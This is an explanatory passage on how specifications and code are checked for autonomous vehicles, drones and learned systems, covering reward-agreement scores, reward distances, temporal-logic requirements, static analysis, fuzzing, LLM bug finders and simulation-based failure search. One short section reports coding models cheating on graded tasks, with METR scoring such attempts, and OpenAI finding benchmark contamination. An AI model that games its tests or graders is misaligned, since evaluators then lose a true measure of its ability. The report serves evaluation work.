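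### Scoring agreement with people

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, published three years later, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards. They called for an automatic one, because nobody can check by hand every behaviour that a reward might encourage in a complex setting.

Researchers have since automated part of the preference check. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward function's ranking of journeys matches a person's. If there are no ties, it equals

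(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement.

In the driving example, a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A risky policy that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise crashes earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so it ranks above staying parked. Most people would rank staying parked higher. The other five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A designer who saw only the score would not know whether the wrong pair involved comfort or crashes, so the list of disagreements matters as much as the score.

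Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 people who work with reinforcement learning. They chose from pairs of reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent looks for food and water. They picked the function that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. The test favoured the score because the researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the same measure they used to judge the agents, whereas a real expert's ranking would contain mistakes.

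A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), asked 11 practitioners to set the eight reward weights themselves for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft must touch down on a pad. This time a person had judged pairs of video clips. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the designer had seen the score and in 20% when the designer had not.

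Only five people worked without the score. Their results averaged 20%, with a reported standard error of 20 percentage points, which means that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. The score probably helps, but the study is too small to show by how much. The work was still slow with the score, as participants who had it changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

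Muslimani and colleagues therefore built a version of the score that a training algorithm can maximise directly, so that software learns the reward from people's comparisons. In three simulated control tasks, the learned rewards did as well as or better than those from the standard method. In theory, under certain conditions, random mistakes in the comparisons don't change which reward scores best, as long as the person is more likely to be right than wrong about every pair, but consistent mistakes do. Once software has maximised the score on a set of comparisons, a high score on that set is no longer evidence that the reward is good, so the designer needs new comparisons to check it.

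### Comparing two reward functions directly

Sometimes developers already have a trusted reward function, as in a benchmark, and need to check whether another one is equivalent to it. They usually train a policy on the new reward and watch what it does. This is slow, and it can mislead them, because training can fail even when the reward is good, and a flaw in a bad reward may have no effect in the test environment. For example, suppose people prefer destination A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks C above B. The policy correctly goes to A until a closed road makes A unreachable, and then it goes to C instead of B.

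Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that requires no training. It has to ignore differences that don't affect the best policy. One such difference is scale, since doubling every reward changes nothing. Another is the safe form of reward shaping known since 1999, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Φ works like height on a hill. The agent gains points for climbing and loses them for descending, so a loop that ends where it began earns nothing overall (exactly nothing when γ is 1).

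EPIC first adjusts each reward by averages that cancel any such Φ. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves and converts it into a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.71 and exact opposites 1. If a code change accidentally reversed the sign of a reward, the new version would be at a distance of 1 from the old one, and a developer could detect the error before training anything.

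Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where an agent has to go round a wall to reach a goal. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward using moves from a random agent, an expert, and a mixture of the two. Then they trained new policies on each reward and scored those policies on the true reward.

| Reward function | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
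|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the first four rewards, a small distance predicts a good policy. The researchers designed Mirage to defeat the method. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random moves seldom reach that spot and expert moves almost never do, so Mirage looks nearly perfect on both samples, but a policy trained on it fails. The flaw resembles a latent bug, and the measure can detect it only if the sample includes its trigger. The mixture of expert and random moves did include that spot, because the expert moves took the agent round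 the wall and the random ones took it off the direct path.

Later measures address weaknesses in EPIC's mathematics. DARD, from 2022, takes account of which moves are possible in the environment. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), co-written by Gleave, who helped to create EPIC, criticises EPIC's guarantee. The guarantee limits how much true reward a policy can lose, but that limit grows with the overall size of the rewards, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies differ little. A small EPIC distance may then allow a loss that is large relative to the difference between those policies.

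Under a STARC measure, a small distance between two reward functions guarantees a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, and a large distance means a large loss is possible. In 49,152 comparisons of random reward functions in tiny environments with 32 states, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.86 for a STARC measure and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. Skalse and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm, where they could only estimate the distance from samples. The estimated distance was 0.90 instead of 0 for two equivalent rewards, and 1.71 for an opposite reward. The order was right, but a developer could not use a fixed cut-off to approve a reward.

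All these measures compare a new reward with a reference reward, but nobody has a true reward function for driving to use as the reference. The measures are therefore more useful for checking that a rewritten or learned reward still matches a trusted one than for establishing that trust.

### Requirements as formulas

Engineers can also use requirements instead of rewards to specify what a system must do. Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004, is a language for requirements on quantities that change over time, such as speed and distance. Its formulas combine comparisons like "distance above 5 m" with words such as "always", "eventually", "and", "or" and "not".

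Each formula has a robustness score, which is positive if a run satisfies the requirement and negative if the run violates it. For "distance always above 5 m", the score is the smallest margin in the run:

min(d − 5)

Readings of 12, 8 and 6 m have margins of 7, 3 and 1, and the score is the smallest of these, +1. A further reading of 4 m would lower the score to −1. "Eventually" takes the largest margin instead of the smallest. "And" takes the lower of two scores, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign.

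These rules are enough to score a conditional requirement, such as "if a pedestrian is within 10 m, the car slows to below 3 m/s within 2 seconds". The requirement holds if the condition is false or the response is true, so its score is the larger of the response's score and the negative of the condition's score. If the pedestrian is 6 m away and the car slows only to 5 m/s in that time, the condition scores 10 − 6 = 4 and the response scores 3 − 5 = −2. The requirement's score is the larger of −4 and −2, which is −2, so the requirement is violated.

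Unlike a pass or fail result, the score shows how close a run came to a violation, and automated searches for failures use it as a guide. However, the −4 in this example is in metres and the −2 is in metres per second, so changing the units can change which number determines the score, although it never changes the score's sign. The score also ignores duration, so a gap of 4 m scores −1 whether it lasts for an instant or an hour.

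### Requirements that conflict or never apply

Requirements that are each reasonable may be impossible to meet together. Suppose a car must brake at 6 m/s² or more when an obstacle is less than 25 m ahead, but must never brake harder than 3 m/s² when a vehicle is less than 10 m behind. The car can't meet both requirements when both conditions hold. An engineer can check the requirements with a solver, which is software that searches for situations that satisfy a set of formulas. But if the engineer searches for any situation that satisfies both requirements, the solver can return an empty road, where neither requirement applies, and the engineer will miss the conflict.

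The engineer should use a solver to check that the specification leaves the car at least one permitted action in every situation that traffic can produce. If it doesn't, the solver can return a counterexample, such as an obstacle 20 m ahead and a van 5 m behind, and someone then has to decide which requirement to relax.

Checking requirements in pairs can miss a conflict among three. The delivery robot on the traffic island could stay, cross or move aside. One rule might forbid blocking people, another entering the road and a third leaving the paved path. Any two of these rules leave the robot one option, but all three leave it none. Thirty requirements form 435 pairs but 4,060 groups of three, so engineers need software to check them.

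A requirement can also pass because its condition was never met, which engineers call a vacuous pass. If no pedestrian comes within 40 m during a test, the conditional requirement above scores at least +30 however fast the car goes. One way to detect this is to replace the required response with its opposite, so that the car must stay above 3 m/s, and run the check again. If the altered requirement also passes, the original result is not evidence of how the car behaves around pedestrians.

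Vacuous passes are common, at least in chip design. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in 1997 that typically about 20% of formulas passed vacuously the first time engineers checked a new design, and that this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the formulas or the assumed environment. Contradictory assumptions are the worst case. If no traffic situation can satisfy everything the engineers have assumed about other drivers, a proof of safety will succeed for any car, even an unsafe one.

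### Ranked rules for driving

When requirements conflict, the specification needs a way to decide between them. Most of the driving rewards that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed simply added up terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, with or without weights. A sum lets a large amount of something minor outweigh something serious. If the reward subtracts 1 point for each second spent waiting behind an obstacle and 500 points for a collision, then waiting longer than 8 minutes and 20 seconds scores worse than hitting the obstacle.

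A strict ranking avoids this, but it forces the designer to put every goal above or below every other one. Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed rulebooks for self-driving cars, which are sets of rules ordered by priority in which some rules may be left unranked against each other. Each rule has a score for how badly a planned path violates it. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more than the other path does, it violates some higher-ranked rule less.

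Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and the car can wait 10 minutes, cross the centre line for 4 seconds to go round, or scrape past the lorry. A rulebook that puts avoiding collisions first ranks scraping past below both alternatives, however long the delay. The car waits if staying in the lane ranks above avoiding delay, and goes round if the order is reversed. If those two rules are unranked, the rulebook doesn't determine whether the car should wait or go round, and the designer learns that someone still has to decide.

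The preference check therefore works on rulebooks too. Before any car drives, an engineer can check whether a rulebook ranks the paths for one scenario the way people would. A single comparison between waiting for a stopped school bus and driving past it would expose a ranking like the one Waymo described in its recall filing. Abouelazm and colleagues report that rulebooks have worked in planning software with only a few critical rules. Driving on public roads requires many more, and each added rule brings new combinations to check.

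### Tests as specifications

For an AI agent that writes code, the specification is often a set of tests. These tests define success, whether developers use them to train the agent or to measure it. A test can be so loose that it accepts bad work, as with the "compiler" that looked up its answers, or so strict that it rejects good work, for example by requiring a function name that is not in the task description.

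In 2026 OpenAI audited two widely used benchmarks for coding agents, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and an agent's solution has to pass tests that the agent can't see. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and reported in February that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate for the rest is probably lower, because OpenAI had selected problems that were likely to be faulty.

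OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The two faults make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original solution can pass a test that a different correct solution would fail. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Developers who used the same tests as a training reward would teach their models to reproduce one particular solution.

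A grader also needs a rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheats, because that rule can greatly change the result. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated one model's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheated passes counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

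### What a check compares

OpenAI's auditors could judge a test only against their own reading of the task's requirements. Every other check has the same limit, because it compares the specification with another statement of what people want, such as a ranking, a reference reward or a written requirement. Muslimani and colleagues warn that the alignment score can mislead the designer if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

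The comparison is most informative when the two statements come from different people or different evidence. Boeing's design for MCAS and its safety analysis both assumed that pilots would react within seconds, so comparing them would have shown no conflict. Similarly, if an expert ranked only clips from dry roads, a reward function that shared the car's assumption of 8 m/s² of braking on every road could get a perfect score.

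## Finding coding errors by analysis and software testing

Once people have decided what a system should do, engineers can look for places where the code does something else. Static analysis examines a program without running it, while testing runs the program on chosen inputs and checks the results. Much of the published evidence comes from the drone autopilots ArduPilot and PX4, because any researcher can read their code and fly them in a simulator.

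### Checking units and frames

A compiler stops a programmer from adding a number to a word, but it treats metres and centimetres as plain numbers. A unit checker records the unit of each variable, follows the units through the arithmetic and reports any line that combines quantities whose units don't match.

*SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an ArduPilot function that predicted the vertical gap between a drone and an obstacle some seconds ahead. It held positions in centimetres and velocities in metres per second, and subtracted metres from centimetres without converting them. If a 10 m gap closes at 2 m/s for 3 seconds, the correct answer is 1,000 − 600 = 400 cm, but the function would compute 1,000 − 6 = 994 cm.

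Programmers could prevent such mistakes by labelling every variable with its unit, but doing this for an existing autopilot would take a lot of work. SA4U instead reads some units from the file that defines the messages between drone and ground station, and infers others from a simulated flight. If the drone's altitude in metres always ends up matching a variable called "target_altitude", that variable is probably in metres too. A solver then checks whether all the units in the program can be consistent.

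SA4U found 14 new bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, at least 12 of which involved a wrong frame of reference. It also detected five of six known bugs. In five randomly chosen files, 12 of its 32 reports were false alarms, often because SA4U didn't recognise a function that converted the units correctly. It can also miss a bug if it infers the wrong unit or too few units. Taylor and colleagues cite an earlier study in which unit errors made up over 10% of bugs in drone firmware, and over 30% of those unit errors caused a crash. The counts for driving software had no category for unit errors.

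*PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021) presents a similar checker for coordinate frames in programs that use ROS. A simple commercial robot can have as many as 81 frames. By ROS convention, a robot's body frame has axes pointing forward, left and up, while a camera's optical frame has them pointing right, down and forward. PhysFrame infers which frame each variable belongs to and checks conversions between them against such conventions. In one mapping program, it found a conversion that switched to the camera's axes and never switched back.

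PhysFrame made 190 reports across 180 projects, and the researchers judged 154 (81%) correct. That percentage slightly overstates the tool's usefulness, because in 100 of the correct reports the programmer had only left a frame label blank, and another 29 concerned misleading names. PhysFrame reported 17 incorrect conversions, the kind of error most likely to put an obstacle in the wrong place, but 9 of those were false alarms. The team sent 52 reports to developers, who answered 18 and accepted 15. PhysFrame checks which way the axes point but not arbitrary angles, so it would not detect a camera mounted 5° away from its stated direction.

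### Ranges instead of values

An analyser can look for overflow by replacing each variable's value with the range of values it might hold, a method called abstract interpretation. In the braking program described earlier, speeds between 0 and 40 m/s are stored as numbers between 0 and 400, whose squares lie between 0 and 160,000. The 16-bit variable holds at most 32,767, so the analyser reports a possible overflow without running the program. The method covers every input in the stated range at once, so if a sound analyser reports no overflow, none can occur within that range.

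The disadvantage is false alarms. If x lies between 0 and 200, so does 200 − x, and a simple analyser calculates that their product could reach 40,000. The product never exceeds 10,000, because one factor shrinks as the other grows, but the analyser doesn't account for this because it reduces each factor to a separate range.

Specialised analysers can avoid most of these alarms. In 2003 Astrée, developed by Patrick Cousot and colleagues in Paris, proved that the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software, a program of 132,000 lines, was free of overflows and other run-time errors. On an earlier program of the same family, the team had cut false alarms from about 1,200 to 11 by adapting the analysis to the kinds of calculation in flight software.

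An analyser's result depends on the input ranges people supply. An analyser given Ariane 4's range of horizontal velocities would have correctly approved the conversion that later destroyed Ariane 5.

### What a proof covers

A proof can also show that a controller keeps a vehicle where it should be. Take the lane controller that removes a fraction k of the error at each step, and add a gust that pushes the car sideways by up to w per step:

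eₙ₊₁ = (1 − k)eₙ + wₙ

If k is between 0 and 1 and the error starts no larger than w/k, it can never grow beyond that, because even the worst gust leaves it at

(1 − k)(w/k) + w = w/k

Engineers can prove that with k = 0.2 and gusts of up to 2 cm per step, the car always stays within 10 cm of the lane centre. Testing could not establish this for every possible sequence of gusts. But the proof assumes that no gust exceeds 2 cm, measurements arrive without delay and the camera is accurate. With the 0.2 m camera offset described earlier, the measured error would stay within 10 cm while the car drove well off centre. The proof also covers only the equation, so engineers must separately prove that the code computes it and use a compiler that translates the code correctly.

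Verification software for neural networks also works with ranges. Suppose a network's output is 0.8p − 0.5q, where p and q are the brightness of two pixels. If neither can change by more than 0.1, the output can't change by more than 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13. A real network has many layers, and the ranges widen at each one, so exact answers take a lot of computation.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford analysed 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved several safety properties and found an input that violated another. They could state these properties as formulas because the inputs were distances, angles and speeds. Nobody has a formula for which images contain a pedestrian, so proofs about camera networks usually establish only that small changes to a particular image won't change the network's answer, which may still be wrong. Kai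 Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that networks could also fail on inputs verified as safe, because the verification software didn't account for rounding errors.

### Testing without the right answer

A tester needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether a program's output is correct. For the braking formula, a calculator is enough. For a network that steers from camera images, nobody knows the exact correct steering angle for each image. Judging a whole drive is no easier because, as Shaw and colleagues point out, a bad outcome doesn't show which of a module's many calls went wrong.

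Metamorphic testing avoids the oracle problem, the lack of a known correct output to test against, by checking how outputs change when the input changes. If a tester mirrors a road scene from left to right, the steering angle should keep its size and change its sign. Suppose a steering network outputs +4° for the original and −1° for the mirror image. The two angles should add up to zero but add up to 3°, so at least one is wrong by 1.5° or more, even though the tester does not know the correct angle.

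A constant offset would explain these numbers. If the correct angle is 2.5° and a bug adds 1.5° to every output, the program returns 2.5 + 1.5 = 4° for the original and −2.5 + 1.5 = −1° for the mirror image. But if a bug doubled every angle, the program would return 5° and −5°, and the test would pass. Mirroring can also raise false alarms, because it puts traffic on the wrong side of the road and reverses the writing on signs. Testers therefore choose scenes where mirroring should simply reverse the angle, and they allow a small tolerance.

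The braking formula has a metamorphic relation of its own, since doubling the speed should quadruple the distance.

| Program | Distance at 10 m/s | Distance at 20 m/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6.25 m | 25 m | 4 |
| Speed misread as km/h | 0.48 m | 1.93 m | 4 |
| 16-bit overflow | 6.25 m | −16 m | −2.6 |

The relation exposes the overflow but misses the unit error, because that error shrinks both distances by the same factor. It would also miss the wrong assumption about wet roads.

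Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun applied the method to the part of Baidu's Apollo that detects obstacles by laser. They added random laser points outside the area the car was examining, which should never make the software lose an object inside that area. The software lost objects in 27 of 1,000 test frames when they added 10 points, and in 335 when they added 1,000. They reported the problem to Baidu eight days before the Uber crash in Tempe, which involved a different company's software.

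### Comparing two programs

Differential testing gives the same input to two programs whose outputs should match, such as an old version and a faster replacement. The outputs of a floating-point version of the braking formula and the 16-bit version would differ at almost any speed above 18.1 m/s. Testing at random speeds between 0 and 40 m/s would therefore expose the overflow in about half of all tests.

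The method has worked very well on compilers. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported finding more than 325 new bugs by generating random programs, translating each with several compilers and comparing the results. CompCert, a compiler whose central part has a formal proof of correctness, did much better than the others. The researchers found a few errors in its unproved parts, but in the proved part they found none of the mistranslations they had seen in other compilers. This is good independent evidence that a proof can remove bugs that ordinary testing misses.

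The outputs of two correct programs may differ slightly because the programs round differently, so a tester has to set a tolerance. Setting it too low causes false alarms, and setting it too high can hide a real bug. Differential testing also misses any mistake that both programs share. Comparing the five PPO implementations with each other would not have revealed the error that all five contained.

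### Fuzzing a drone

Fuzzing runs a program on a huge number of generated inputs to find failures. Ordinary fuzzers detect software crashes, but a drone can fly into the ground while its software keeps running normally. Fuzzers for robotic vehicles therefore need an oracle based on how the vehicle moves.

Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *RVFUZZER*, used the controller's tracking error. Their tool changes a setting during a simulated flight and then averages the gap between the state r that the controller wants and the measured state x over a time window w:

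deviation = (1/w) ∫ |r − x| dt

If a drone should hold a roll angle of 0° but measures 2°, 6°, 8° and 8° over four seconds, the average deviation is 6°. An average deviation above a set threshold counts as a malfunction. The tool separately checks whether the drone still follows its mission. It also changes conditions such as the wind and doesn't need the source code.

ArduPilot has 247 adjustable control parameters, too many for a tester to try every combination. The search relies on the assumption that once raising a parameter makes the drone unstable, raising it further won't make it stable again. It can then find the safe limit by repeatedly halving the interval, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 possible values. If the assumption is wrong for some parameter, the search may miss a second unsafe region.

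RVFuzzer can find misspecification as well as coding errors. In some cases the program failed to enforce a parameter's documented range, and in others it enforced the range correctly but the range included dangerous values. A tester who judged correctness by the documentation would have missed the dangerous ranges. But if RVFuzzer evaluates a flight using the controller's own measurements, it cannot detect a sensor offset.

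Kim, Ozmen and colleagues (2021), in *PGFUZZ*, used written safety rules instead. They took 56 rules from the drones' documentation and other sources and turned them into temporal-logic formulas. Each formula gives a distance to violation, like the robustness score described earlier, and the fuzzer favours inputs that reduce this distance. One rule allows ArduPilot to release its parachute only if the motors are armed, the drone isn't in an acrobatic mode, it isn't climbing and it is high enough. Fuzzing showed that ArduPilot did not check the first three conditions properly, so a drone could release its parachute while climbing and then crash.

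Rule-based fuzzing can find only violations of rules that somebody wrote. For example, a rule might require a failsafe to be on whenever the engine is above 100°C. If a programmer mistakenly compares a Fahrenheit reading with 100, the failsafe comes on at about 38°C, but the program still satisfies the rule. Fuzzing can catch this mistake only if the rule also requires the failsafe to stay off below 100°C.

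*ConTest* describes a third fuzzer, which uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that should keep falling as a vehicle settles towards its target. One such function for the lane controller is the squared error. If the squared error keeps rising, the controller is unstable.

| Fuzzer | Software tested | Bugs found | New bugs | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVFuzzer | ArduPilot, PX4 | 89 | 87 | 8 |
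| PGFuzz | ArduPilot, PX4, Paparazzi | 156 | 156 | 106 |
| ConTest | ArduPilot, PX4 | 253 | 58 | 54 |

An unconfirmed bug may still be real, since developers may not have replied by the time of publication. They may also not consider it a fault when a program accepts a setting no sensible operator would choose. Developers may have found PGFuzz's reports easier to accept because many of its rules came from their own documentation.

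### Testing the code that trains a model

The program that trains a model needs different tests, because a faulty run often produces a model that works fairly well. Giray (2020), in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 141 studies and found that testing was by far the most popular topic, but engineers had only prototype tools with weak experimental support. Several simple checks need no special tool.

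A unit test compares the output of a small part of the program with an answer worked out by hand. Running one on the earlier two-text batch would have exposed the gradient-accumulation bug, because the faulty code returned 1.5 instead of 1.1. A unit test for a reward can check that a fluent text that people like scores higher than a fluent text they dislike. Running this check on the final reward would have exposed OpenAI's reversed signs before training started. A test of the reward model alone would have passed, because the error came later in the calculation.

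Before training, a classifier with 10 equally likely categories should have a loss of about ln 10, or 2.30. A very different value suggests a mistake in the loss or in the starting parameters. The engineer can then train on a tiny batch of perhaps ten examples, which a large model should memorise, bringing the loss close to zero. If it can't, the program may be blocking the gradient or changing the labels between passes. Passing this test doesn't show that the program is minimising the intended loss or that the data are right, since networks can also memorise wrong labels.

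When a trusted implementation exists, engineers can load the same parameters and batch into both programs and compare the loss and gradients after one step. This works much better than comparing final scores, which vary by chance. In reinforcement learning, both programs must also receive the same recorded actions and rewards, or random choices will soon make their results differ.

### Planting faults

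A program may pass all its tests because it is correct or because the tests are weak. Mutation testing distinguishes these cases by making small deliberate changes to the code, called mutants, and running the tests on each. A test detects a mutant by failing on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants detected.

Suppose the braking program has only two tests, both at 20 m/s. It must brake when the gap is 20 m and must not brake when the gap is 30 m. A mutant that divides by a instead of 2a computes a braking distance of 50 m, so it brakes at 30 m and fails the second test. Another mutant replaces v² with 20v. At 20 m/s both expressions equal 400, so this mutant passes both tests, although at 10 m/s it would compute a braking distance of 12.5 m instead of 6.25 m. Because this mutant survives, the engineer knows to add a test at another speed.

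Some mutants survive because the change makes no difference to the program's behaviour, and someone has to examine each survivor to identify these false alarms. Planted faults are also simpler than many real ones. In 2014, René Just and colleagues studied 357 real faults in five Java programs and found that 73% were linked to common mutants, meaning that tests which caught the real fault also caught the mutant. Mutants are poor substitutes for some other faults, including missing code, such as an omitted speed limit.

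Mutation testing takes much more computation with learned models, because each change to the training program requires new training runs. DeepCrime, a tool that Nargiz Humbatova and two colleagues presented in 2021, plants faults modelled on real ones, such as wrong labels or a badly chosen loss function. It trains the original and changed versions several times and uses a statistical test to decide whether the test data reveals a difference between them.

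### Language models as bug finders

Language models can read code and documentation that no one has turned into formal rules. Early work used them for narrow tasks. For example, *SAFLITE* (2024) asks a model whether a proposed test might make a drone break a written policy, so that a fuzzer can concentrate on promising tests.

In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated much more of the process for PX4 and ArduPilot. Static analysis first traces how each command to the drone affects the rest of the code. A language model uses the trace to suggest a possible bug, and a second program, also built on a language model, writes a test for that bug and runs it in a simulator. Another model then checks the flight log for the predicted misbehaviour, so each suggested bug has its own oracle.

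| Stage | Possible bugs remaining |
|---|---|
| Suggested from the code | 428 |
| Testable in the simulator | 193 |
| Reported after the log check | 147 |
| Accepted by two human experts | 107 |
| After removing duplicates | 105 |

Several of the bugs would not crash the software. PX4 could acknowledge a command to pause and still fly towards the next waypoint, because two modules had different values for the current target. It could also accept a new no-fly zone without rechecking the mission it had already loaded. ArduPilot accepted a negative number of repetitions for a servo movement and could later treat it as a huge positive number. For example, a program that reads −1 as an unsigned 16-bit number gets 65,535. More than half of the 105 bugs were mistakes in handling a command's inputs, and eight involved safeguards that failed to apply.

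The experts rejected 40 of the 147 reports, a false-alarm rate of 27%. In a separate test, the log check missed 6 of 25 flaws that the full system had previously reported and the experts had confirmed, so some of the 46 suggestions it discarded in the main run may also have been correct. Another 235 suggestions were never tested because they depended on hardware such as cameras and grippers. Liang and colleagues report no confirmation from the developers of PX4 or ArduPilot, so this evidence is weaker than PGFuzz's 106 confirmed bugs. They argue that earlier fuzzers could not have found these kinds of flaw, but they did not run the fuzzers for comparison.

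The static analysis mattered because the model's results depended on which code it received. In a small trial with one known PX4 bug, GPT-5.4 found the bug in all three attempts when given only the relevant code. When given the complete source files, it missed the bug every time and reported simpler problems such as integer overflow. The traces raised the number of suggested bugs from 17 to 28 on PX4, whose modules communicate indirectly, but only from 22 to 23 on ArduPilot, where the connections are easier to follow. These are counts of suggestions, not of confirmed bugs.

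Outside robotics, *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) tested a language model's ability to find bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many robots also use. Its tool, BugStone, turns one repaired bug into a rule and looks for similar mistakes elsewhere. Using 135 rules, it flagged more than 22,000 possible violations. The researchers examined 400 and confirmed 246 (62%) as new problems. On a benchmark of known repairs, the tool's precision was 92%. At ten minutes per report, an engineer would need about 3,700 hours to check all 22,000, or roughly two years of full-time work.

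Anthropic's review of the Claude Code bug also suggests that context matters, but the company tested its own models on one bug whose location it already knew. A model searching an unfamiliar autopilot can't be guided to the bug in this way. Without a simulator or another independent check, an engineer must investigate every plausible suggestion by hand.

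## Testing the whole system in simulation and on the road

In one simulated test of Baidu's Apollo driving system, the sensing software reliably detected a stopped vehicle about 20 m ahead. The car could brake at 6 m/s² and needed only about 6.5 m to stop, but it still hit the vehicle. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, traced the collision to a later stage of planning, which smooths the path for passengers' comfort and kept the car from braking at full strength. Separate tests of detection at that range, braking and ride comfort would not have revealed the problem, so engineers have to test the complete system to find such faults.

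### Why sound parts fail together

A part that works correctly can still act on wrong input from another part. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems with Hypothesis Validation* (2026) describes an Apollo car that stayed behind an almost stationary vehicle although it had room to overtake. The planner responded correctly to its input, but the prediction software had wrongly predicted that the other vehicle would get in the way. The faulty code was a filter that programmers had added to make the car less cautious. *Txt2Sce* (2025) traced a crash in the Autoware software to two planning modules whose labels for the same path no longer matched.

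Delays also add up. If the camera, the perception software, the planner and the brakes each have a limit of 0.1 s, the car can react 0.4 s late even when all four meet it. At 20 m/s, it travels 8 m in that time.

Testing one part of the system on recordings removes the feedback between the car and the road. Video from human drivers shows the road from near the lane centre in almost every frame. When a lane detector's output steers the car, a small error moves the car off centre, the next image is less like the recorded frames, and the next error may be larger.

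For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one expert at each of nine companies in six countries. Nearly all described testing in several environments, from pure software simulation, through simulation with the real electronics connected, to complete vehicles. Simulation lets companies run large numbers of rare or dangerous scenarios cheaply, but pure software simulation can't expose hardware failures or real communication delays.

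### Searching for a failure

Falsification is an automated search for a situation in which the system violates its specification. The engineer first turns a scenario into a few adjustable numbers and sets a range for each. For a pedestrian crossing in front of a car, *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) used the car's speed, the distance at which the pedestrian sets off and the pedestrian's walking speed.

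The search software picks values within those ranges, runs the scenario in a simulator and scores the run with a measure such as the robustness score described earlier or the smallest gap between car and pedestrian. An optimiser uses the scores to propose new scenarios, and the cycle repeats until time runs out. SimFusion's optimiser is a genetic algorithm. It favours the most dangerous scenarios, mixes the numbers from two of them to make a new one, and adds small random changes.

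Take the car whose designer assumed 8 m/s² of braking on every road, and suppose it now starts to brake 5 m early as a safety margin. If the road allows a deceleration of a, the gap left when the car stops is

v²/16 + 5 − v²/2a

The search may vary the speed and the grip of the road.

| Run | Speed (m/s) | Deceleration the road allows (m/s²) | Gap left (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 8 | 5.0 |
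| 2 | 15 | 7 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 18 | 6 | −1.8 |

The optimiser uses each change that shrinks the gap to choose the direction of the next one, and by the fourth run the car needs 1.8 m more road than is available.

The overflow bug is harder to find this way. On a dry road, a car with that bug stops 5 m short of the obstacle at every speed up to 18.1 m/s, and just above that speed it doesn't brake at all. The score stays at 5 m until the bug is triggered, so the optimiser can do no better than guess. If speeds range from 0 to 20 m/s, about one guess in ten lands in the faulty range. A bug that required three independent conditions, each met by about one guess in ten, would take about a thousand guesses to find.

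Drone researchers hold a yearly competition based on this kind of search. Entrants write software that places box-shaped obstacles in an area of 70 by 40 m to make a drone with PX4's obstacle-avoidance system fly too close to one. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) defines too close as less than 1.5 m. According to *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026), entrants also score points for variety, which is sensible because near-copies of one failure reveal little more than the first.

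### What a search found in Apollo

Kim and colleagues ran 20,635 simulated tests of Apollo 7.0, a version from late 2021. In 520 of them, the car hit something, got stuck or failed to complete its mission. The researchers used Apollo's internal messages and the simulator's data to sort these failures into 156 distinct cases, and traced the cases by hand to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown. In a separate comparison of nine-hour runs, their search found 10 distinct bugs and random testing found 4.

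At least 407 of the 520 failures involved no collision. One cause left cars stuck at stop signs. Apollo stops a car by placing a virtual wall in front of it, and only the stop-sign routine can remove a wall placed for a stop sign. If a failed lane change made the car replan its route after its front had crossed the stop line, Apollo switched to the routine for ordinary lane driving, so the wall stayed and the car waited indefinitely.

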